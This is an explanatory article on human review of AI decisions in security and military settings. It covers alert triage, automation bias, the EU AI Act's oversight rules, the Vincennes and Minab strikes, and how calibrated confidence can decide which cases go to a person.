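# Human intervention when AI is uncertain: reviewing security decisions, learning when to distrust an AI, and repairing trust after failures

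## What it means to keep a person in the loop

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, an AI's decision takes effect only after a person has reviewed it. Organisations use this arrangement when the AI is fast and usually right but a mistake could do serious harm. Examples include software that sorts security alerts, systems that propose military targets, and coding agents that ask permission before they run a command. The person is there to catch the AI's errors, and whether they do depends on which cases they see, what they know that the AI does not, and how much they still check after the AI has been right a few hundred times. Psychologists and engineers were studying these problems in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits decades before modern AI.

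### One alert, from detection to action

Suppose an employee receives an emailed invoice with malware in the attachment, and the company's email security software recognises the file only after delivery. Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)* describes how one such product, Defender for Office 365, gathers every message containing that file into a cluster and checks where the messages are. If they are in people's mailboxes, the software proposes a "soft delete", which removes them but leaves them recoverable for a time. By default, the proposal waits for approval from the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates security alerts.

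A person can step in at several points along this path. An administrator decides beforehand which kinds of cluster may skip approval, though clusters of more than 10,000 messages always need it. An analyst can approve or refuse a pending deletion. If the deletion ran automatically, an analyst can find it in the history and move the messages back to the inbox if they are still in the mailbox. But if the software had classified the invoice as harmless, there would have been no alert and no deletion to approve.

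In Microsoft's sister product for laptops and servers, an analyst who never opens the queue in effect rejects everything in it. Pending actions lapse after seven days, and the software treats the lapse as a refusal, according to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

In an arrangement often called human-on-the-loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can halt or reverse what it does. Under full automation, or human-out-of-the-loop, the AI acts and people at most audit the results later. In the invoice example, an approval step puts the analyst in the loop. With automatic deletion, the same software can leave the analyst on the loop or out of it, depending on whether anybody is reading the history.

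Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, divide the range more finely, into five levels:

| Level | What the software does | What the analysts do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects logs | Investigate and respond by hand |
| 1 | Scores alerts and suggests actions | Make every decision |
| 2 | Prepares a response, such as cutting a server off the network | Approve the critical actions |
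| 3 | Acts by itself on defined tasks | Supervise, and handle what the AI flags as uncertain or new |
| 4 | Runs the whole response | Audit and set policy |

Labels in this area are inconsistent. Mohsin and colleagues label Level 3 "human-in-the-loop" but then describe it as on-the-loop, and they class Level 2 as on-the-loop although its critical actions wait for approval. A simple test resolves most of this confusion. If the action goes ahead when nobody responds, nobody is in the loop.

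### False alarms, missed threats and base rates

A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags as a threat, such as a genuine invoice that it takes for malware. A false negative is a threat that it passes as harmless. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other when they set the alarm threshold, but they cannot choose how many threats there are. The base rate is the share of examined items that are threats, and in security it is tiny.

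Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out in 2000 what this means for the person reading the alarms. The example is a small office network that logs about 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Give it a detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand, and a day looks like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
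|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 2 | 0 (false negatives) | 2 |
| Harmless event | 100 (false positives) | 99,898 | 99,998 |
| Total | 102 | 99,898 | 100,000 |

Only about 2% of the alarms are real, even though the detector sounds excellent. An analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98% of the time but would miss both intrusions. Axelsson calculated that for two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only one in 100,000 harmless events. Catching more intrusions hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. At the one-in-100,000 false alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real if the detector finds 70% of intrusions instead of all of them.

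Although most of Axelsson's inputs were assumptions, the arithmetic holds for any rare threat. The true share of false alarms in working SOCs is hard to determine. Mohsin and colleagues cite "up to 99%" in one place and "as much as 80%" in another.

### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an AI despite the risk that it is wrong. Reliance is what the person does with the AI's output: follow it, check it or reject it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) makes this distinction in a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It describes a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action unless circumstances prevent it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely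 on a system they distrust. For example, an analyst with three hundred alerts left at the end of a shift may approve whatever a filter proposes despite having a low opinion of it.

Trustworthiness is how competent and reliable the system is, and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes it from trust. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the system's real capabilities. (Calibrated confidence describes the AI's own estimates, and means that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.) Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Trust can also be too coarse to reflect how the system's performance varies between tasks. A filter may be nearly perfect on known malware and poor on new attacks, so an analyst who trusts it equally on both will trust it too little on known malware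 or too much on new attacks.

This matters in practice because some designs let trust decide how much review there is. Mohsin and colleagues set an AI's autonomy A, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the formula

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

where C is the complexity of the task, R its risk, T the level of trust, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Human involvement is whatever remains, 1 − A. Take a task with complexity and risk both at 0.8, and weights of 0.5. With trust at 0.5, autonomy comes to 0.6, which is the top of Level 2. Raise trust to 0.9 and autonomy becomes 0.92, which is Level 4, although the task is exactly as complex and risky as before. That is sensible if T follows how good the AI is. Mohsin and colleagues do build T from past performance, explainability and uncertainty, but they also describe it as the analyst's confidence. If T drifts up because the analysts have grown comfortable, the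 formula takes the reviewer off a dangerous task for a bad reason.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes, because the AI can be right or wrong and the person can follow or reject it.

| | Person follows the AI | Person rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance: the malware goes | Under-reliance: the malware stays |
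| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: a genuine invoice goes | Appropriate reliance: the invoice stays |

An analyst can score well on this table without using any judgement. If the AI is right on 90 alerts out of 100, an analyst who approves everything makes 90 correct decisions and catches none of the ten errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten of them sort decisions in this way. They add that the table cannot separate people who recognised good advice from people who happened to agree with it. Likewise, an analyst who would have deleted the genuine invoice anyway is counted the same as one who judged it correctly at first and then deferred to the software.

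Another ten of the experiments deal with this by recording people's own answer before they see the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures that use these initial answers. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a right answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they give up a wrong answer when the advice is right. An analyst who approves everything would score perfectly on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance, so the measures can detect rubber-stamping. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were laypeople, so this work is better evidence about how to measure reliance than about how SOC analysts behave.

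### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied it in pilots of highly automated aircraft and divided the resulting mistakes into two types. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In a security operations center (SOC), errors of omission follow the detector's false negatives, and errors of commission typically follow its false positives.

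Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students did a simulated flight task that required responses to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had told the students with the aid that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid didn't announce, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

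The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They also underestimated its reliability, putting it at around 81% when it was 94%. Yet they still depended on it when they should have looked at the gauges, so their over-reliance is hard to explain as simply too much trust.

These were undergraduates earning course credit, but the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that experts as well as novices become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not prevent it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an example from outside the laboratory. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office, which involved no AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches.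 Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was faulty.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Experimenters have provoked it by letting people watch an algorithm make mistakes. The definition excludes an analyst who doubts an alarm when 98% of alarms are false, because that doubt is reasonable. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper supplied much of the field's vocabulary, called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They argued that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate. On that view, some apparent stubbornness in users results from design mistakes. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function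 without due regard for how it affects the people who remain.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These include stepping in when something abnormal happens, which is often the hardest part of the job.

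The operator then has to do the hardest part of the job with the least practice. Manual skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the process behaves, which people build by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that plants at the time relied on the skills of former manual operators and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. An operator who takes over suddenly also doesn't know what the process is doing. Manual operators would come into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency doesn't allow time for that.

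Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. More fundamentally, Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, since the operator then has no good basis for overruling it.

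The last point is weaker in a SOC when the analyst has information the software lacks, for example from phoning a supplier to ask whether an invoice is genuine. Bainbridge also allowed that operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and SOC analysts handle many. The loss of skill should therefore appear mainly in the kinds of case that the AI now settles by itself, because analysts no longer see those. The paper draws on other people's studies, reports no experiment of its own, and leaves open how quickly such skills fade.

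Bainbridge recommended that a system shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Elsewhere, operators should run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if management rejects that idea, practise on a simulator. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

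## The case for human intervention in security decisions, and its limits

Bainbridge's complaint about monitoring is strongest when the reviewer sees the same data as the machine and judges it less well. People who still want a human reviewer usually argue that a person knows things the model doesn't, that attackers change their methods, that some actions can't be undone, or that somebody has to answer for the result. Each argument holds only under a certain condition, which often isn't met in practice.

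### What a reviewer can add

A detector works only from the data it receives, but the analyst in the invoice example can phone the supplier, or may know that the finance department changed its payment software last week. Mohsin and colleagues list lack of context among the main weaknesses of AI in security operations centres. The AI has trouble recognising subtle attacks and connecting the clues an intruder leaves when moving from one machine to the next.

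This helps only if the reviewer has the extra information when making the decision, and enough time to use it. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations leave nearly half uninvestigated. At five minutes each, 3,000 alerts would take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. An analyst with twenty seconds per alert has no time to phone a supplier and will have little information that the software lacks.

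Past accuracy is a less reliable guide to future accuracy in security than in weather forecasting, because attackers can adapt to the model. They can buy the product that a company uses, test their files against it and send the ones that get through. A filter that was right on 99% of last year's attacks may therefore do much worse on this year's.

But a person helps only if they do better than the AI on the new attacks, which is far from certain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues on cases unlike those the AI had learned from. In three difficult tasks, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. Analysts who follow new attacks for a living may do better than Liu's participants, but an organisation would have to measure that. An approval step also does nothing about new attacks that never raise an alert.

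The case for human review is most intuitive when an action is irreversible. An analyst can move a soft-deleted email back to the inbox, but nobody can recall a missile after it hits. Review makes sense only if waiting does less damage than acting wrongly, and waiting can also cause irreversible damage. Ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files and demands payment to unlock them, keeps spreading while a request to disconnect the infected server sits in a queue. Splitting the action is often better. Software can immediately cut a suspicious laptop off the network, which is annoying but easy to reverse, and let a person decide whether to wipe it.

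### Someone to answer for the decision

When a strike kills civilians or a hospital loses its network, the public, the courts and the victims want to know who decided. A named approver gives them someone to ask. Holding that person responsible is fair only if they had the power to refuse and enough information to know when to use it. Otherwise, requiring approval gives the organisation someone to blame but doesn't improve the decision.

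Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a prominent attempt to write those powers into law. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

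The Article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so in some uses a supervisor with a stop button may be enough. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work.

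All this gives the overseer powers but sets no standard for how many errors they should catch. Awareness of automation bias may not help much. Skitka's students knew their automated aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

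Even then, Article 14 will not cover much of the security work for which people most often make the case for human review. The Act exempts AI designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts security staff. The Commission does not consider it high-risk, because it serves only cybersecurity and operates separately from the systems that control the grid. By the same reasoning, a typical filter for security alerts would probably fall outside Article 14.

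### When a review pays for itself

All of these arguments can hold for a given decision and a review can still be a waste of money. Whether it is depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the AI is wrong
- d, the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output
- f, the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one
- E, the cost of an AI error
- F, the cost of a wrong override
- c, the cost of the review itself, including the delay

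Without review, a decision costs pE on average. With review, the organisation always pays c. It also pays E when the AI is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − d), and F when the AI is right and the reviewer overturns it, which happens with probability (1 − p)f. Review is cheaper when

c + p(1 − d)E + (1 − p)fF < pE

which simplifies to

p·d·E > (1 − p)·f·F + c

The left side is the damage that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the damage that the reviewer causes plus the price of the reviewer's time. Solving for p gives the break-even point, the error rate above which review pays:

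p* = (fF + c) / (dE + fF)

As an invented example, suppose that an error costs 1,000, a wrong override costs 50, a review costs 10, and the reviewer overturns 5% of correct outputs. If the reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors, the break-even point is 12.5 / 502.5, or about 2.5%. If the reviewer corrects only one error in ten, it is 12.5 / 102.5, or about 12.2%. The table also covers a much worse reviewer and a much costlier error.

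| Share of AI errors the reviewer corrects (d) | Break-even p if an error costs 1,000 | Break-even p if an error costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 100% (never worth it) | 12.2% |

An AI's uncertainty alone does not justify a review, because the reviewer must also be able to catch the error. Suppose the AI has an 8% chance of being wrong about an alert, and a review costs 12.3. A reviewer who corrects half of all errors prevents 40 in expected damage, so the review is clearly worth doing. A reviewer who corrects one in ten prevents only 8, which is less than the review costs.

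Higher stakes strengthen the case for review, but only in proportion to d. Making the error ten times as harmful lowers the break-even point about as much as making the reviewer ten times as good. If d is zero, review is not worthwhile at any value of E.

The formula treats p and d as separate, an assumption that favours review. A blurred image that confuses the AI will often confuse the analyst too, so d may be lowest where p is highest. d can also fall over a long shift, as the reviewer approves one correct output after another. An organisation that measures d on easy cases, or with fresh reviewers, will overestimate how much its review step helps.

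### Iran Air 655

In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Data in the ship's combat system, Aegis, indicated a climbing airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further, stating that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel within range of enemy aircraft.

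Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. But the case is an example of algorithm aversion only if the crew knew what the system's data showed and disbelieved it. People who are under attack, or think they are, can also misread a display, and then a clearer display would help more than telling them to trust machines.

On either reading, the disaster belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality, because the machine was correct and the people overrode it. In the worked example, a wrong override did a twentieth as much harm as an AI error, which is reasonable if the override leaves a suspicious email in an inbox for a while. On the *Vincennes*, the override was irreversible and killed 290 people, so F was far larger.

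The usual argument from irreversibility assumes that the machine is about to act and a person might stop it. A rule that let people veto a shot, but not override the system's identification in order to fire, would have saved the airliner. The same rule would have left the ship defenceless whenever the system mistook an attacker for an airliner, so a captain would understandably reject it.

### The school in Minab

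On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in those first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and generated plans of attack.

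No official findings have appeared, although US lawmakers demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had yet to release them. The public's information comes from satellite images and from officials talking to journalists, and the accounts differ in emphasis.

All of them include old information. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and it had its own entrances by early 2016, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In March the newspaper quoted an American official who said an intelligence error about the location probably caused the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt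 the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

Other reports put more weight on the AI and on how people used it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. Despite its title, the summary lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as causes. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note saying that the site was a school. But according to O'Connor, former officials say that AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

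These explanations call for different remedies. If the reviewers had only the old record, d was close to zero, and a second or third approver looking at that record would have changed nothing. They needed a recent photograph, or an automatic check against a public map that flagged the site as a school, an idea The Decoder attributes to some targeting experts. If the warning was available and nobody looked, more time and staff might have saved the school. The missed note and the staffing cuts suggest that this explains at least some of the failure.

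Either way, people may still have had something to offer in this case. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, though Maven may well have improved since. But reviewers can only use their skill at reading images if they have a recent image and time to look at it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small".

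The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. Intelligence analysts would almost always review all the relevant imagery after a notable strike to work out what had happened. KEYT reported that nobody had ordered this review by early July, although a separate investigation was under way. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

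### Do people make a good AI worse?

In experiments, a capable person working with a capable AI often does worse than the AI alone, although the case for review has so far assumed the reverse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, then, an organisation that cared only about what these experiments measured should have used the better performer alone.

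The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations relative to the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to the review step discussed here.

Two tasks from one of the underlying studies show the split in percentages. Both tasks used the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

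| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI alone made 27 errors per 100 images, and people and the AI together made 10. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the 27, so d was at least 63%. In the hotel review task, people introduced at least four more errors per 100 reviews than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it, and if so, the hotel review result supports Bainbridge's complaint.

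The problem persists in newer evidence. *Confirmation bias* points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, which might have been a sign of progress. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later repeated the review for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, people with AI still performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. As AI improves, human involvement will lower accuracy in more security tasks.

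The best reply is that most of these experiments measure performance, while a security team should care about damage. An accuracy score counts every mistake equally and ignores the cost of review, which amounts to setting E equal to F and c to zero. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A mediocre reviewer corrects 30 of those errors but overturns 45 of the 900 right outputs. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%, so an experiment would record a loss. At the costs in the earlier example, however, the corrections save 30,000, the wrong overrides cost 2,250 and the reviews cost 10,000, which leaves the organisation 17,750 better off. This reply works only when missing an AI error is much worse than overturning a right answer, so it doesn't apply to cases like the *Vincennes*.

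Most experiments in the 2024 review also gave participants little chance to learn where an AI fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the review's 74 papers and found that only ten had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study gave people 30 cases in a single session.

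Results with such feedback averaged 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the person or the AI alone, and results without it averaged 0.17 below. When people received the AI's explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse, at 0.31 below. With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30 above. However, the uncertainty ranges for both positive figures include zero, and no study deliberately varied feedback, so another difference between the studies may explain the results. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to settle this.

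Results also depend on who the participants are. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other people did. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US military academy a target identification task and compared them with 702 members of the public. The cadets were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion, but they were taking a twelve-minute survey for course credit, which is very different from making decisions in a command post.

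Another option is to give people a separate part of the task instead of asking them to redo the AI's work. In most of the decision tasks in the 2024 review, the AI and the person each made the whole judgement, with the person going last. Only three experiments gave them separate parts. Those came out ahead by 0.22 standard deviations, but with only four results, that could easily be chance. Dividing the work is also linked to better results in the much larger collection in *AutoAnalysis*, but this too is only a correlation. In the invoice example, the software would judge the attachment and the analyst would phone the supplier. At Minab, a person could have been given the job of finding out what the building was by then, before being asked to approve the strike.

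## How a system decides which cases to pass to a person

Few organisations can have a person check every decision an AI makes, so they need a rule for choosing the cases. Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. A typical system first estimates its uncertainty as a number, then adjusts that number to match how often the system is right. It then compares the expected losses from acting, doing nothing and asking a person, and chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.

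### Where the uncertainty signal comes from

Most detectors are classifiers, which give each item a probability of belonging to each class. A filter might give an emailed invoice a 0.03 probability of containing malware. The classifier already produces this probability, so using it as a signal requires no extra computation. But the classifier learned to produce it from past examples, so it may be unreliable for a file unlike any of them.

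An organisation can also run several models on the same file, or ask one language model the same question several times, and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This costs more and fails when the models make the same mistake. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tested the approach on models that screen web requests and escalate the suspicious ones. Each model judged a request four times, with the question worded differently each time. When the same number of harmless requests were escalated, a rule that used both the score and the spread of the answers caught fewer attacks than the score alone. Pairing two different models was never significantly better than using the better one.

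A language model can also state its confidence as a number, which is useful because companies often sell access to a model without revealing its internal probabilities. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be more reliable than those probabilities. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes an alert-sorting system in which one language model classifies an alert, another challenges the classification and a third gives a verdict with a confidence. The instructions reserve confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports. A verdict of "false positive" closes the alert, possibly with no further human review. Such instructions do not guarantee that the model is calibrated, so someone has to check its stated confidence against how often its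 verdicts are correct.

### Measuring calibration

Calibrated confidence matches accuracy, but nobody can check that on a single answer. Researchers therefore sort many answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

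ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.075. The model is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the bottom one, but the ECE does not show this because it treats both kinds of gap the same way. The ECE also depends on how many bins the researcher chooses.

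A low ECE doesn't mean a score is useful for deferral. This model was right 79 times out of 100, so if it had reported 79% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such a score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so a system could not use it to choose which cases to defer. Researchers measure how well a score separates them using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

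An organisation can correct a miscalibrated score if it knows the true answers for enough past cases. A common method, temperature scaling, converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts the result back to a probability. The organisation chooses the T that best fits the known cases. With T = 2, a score of 0.01 becomes about 0.09. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of models built to output probabilities, describes one study in which recalibration cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. Temperature scaling leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, so it cannot fix a poor ranking.

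Recalibration can also go wrong if attacks are much more common in the test data than in real traffic. Kisielewicz and colleagues calibrated their scores as if half of all requests were attacks. They calculate that if only one request in a thousand is an attack, a score of 0.9 means a probability of about 0.9%, because odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced data become 9 to 999. An analyst who reads that score as a 90% chance of an attack overestimates the probability by about 100 times.

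### How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Language models are overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Their average stated confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct. The models were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from a law school entrance test, and underconfident on easy science questions. In the hardest version of a task about predicting how long a person would live, they stated 34.2% confidence when the true chance of being right was 9.6%. This pattern is bad for deferral because hard cases most need to reach a person.

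Calibration also differs a lot between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reported on 15 models that each answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times. ECE ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right 82.7% of the time, but its ECE of 0.086 was only the sixth lowest. A single human volunteer with internet access scored 0.053.

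The most extreme overconfidence comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 valid problems, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. Letting the model choose the problems probably exaggerated the gap, since it would tend to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they don't measure its confidence in a finished answer.

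Yet the forecasts ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. Scores like these are good enough for a rule such as "review the least confident 5% of cases", which needs only a ranking, but far too inaccurate for a rule that multiplies a probability by a cost. None of these three studies used security alerts, so a SOC would have to measure calibration on its own alerts.

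### From a probability to a decision

Let p be the calibrated probability that an alert is a real attack. (In the earlier break-even formula, p was the chance that the AI is wrong.) As an invented example, suppose that a missed attack costs 1,000, a false alarm that blocks something harmless costs 50, and a review costs 10. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are then:

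- dismiss the alert: 1,000p
- block automatically: 50(1 − p)
- send it to the reviewer: 10

Dismissing is cheaper than reviewing when 1,000p < 10, which means p is below 0.01. Blocking is cheaper than reviewing when 50(1 − p) < 10, which means p is above 0.80. Between those values, the system should pass the case to a person.

| Probability of attack | Dismiss | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
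| 0.005 | 5 | 49.75 | 10 | Dismiss |
| 0.05 | 50 | 47.5 | 10 | Review |
| 0.50 | 500 | 25 | 10 | Review |
| 0.90 | 900 | 5 | 10 | Block |

The range of attack probabilities that sends an alert to a person is lopsided because missing an attack does more harm than acting on a false alarm. An alert that is 98% likely to be harmless goes to a person, while one that is 85% likely to be an attack doesn't. A rule such as "defer whenever the AI is less than 90% confident" would dismiss the first alert unread and send the second for an unnecessary review.

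The band also explains why reviewing alarms can make sense even when nearly all of them are false. In Axelsson's example of a small office network, two of the day's 102 alarms were real. At these costs, ignoring them all would cost 2,000, blocking them all would cost 5,000, and reviewing them all would cost 1,020.

Different costs can change the band completely. A false alarm that leads to bombing the wrong building is at least as bad as a missed target. If a false alarm cost 50,000 instead of 50, the system could act without review only above p = 0.9998. Few AI systems can estimate probabilities that precisely, so in practice this is an argument for reviewing every strike.

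### What an imperfect reviewer changes

Real reviewers miss some attacks and block some harmless items. If a reviewer misses a share m of the attacks and wrongly blocks a share h of the harmless alerts, a review costs

10 + 1,000·m·p + 50·h·(1 − p)

Comparing this with the costs of dismissing and blocking gives a new band for each reviewer:

| Attacks the reviewer misses | Harmless alerts the reviewer blocks | Dismiss below | Block above |
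|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.010 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.014 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.019 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.030 | 0.064 |
| 75% | 10% | 0.048 | 0.048 |

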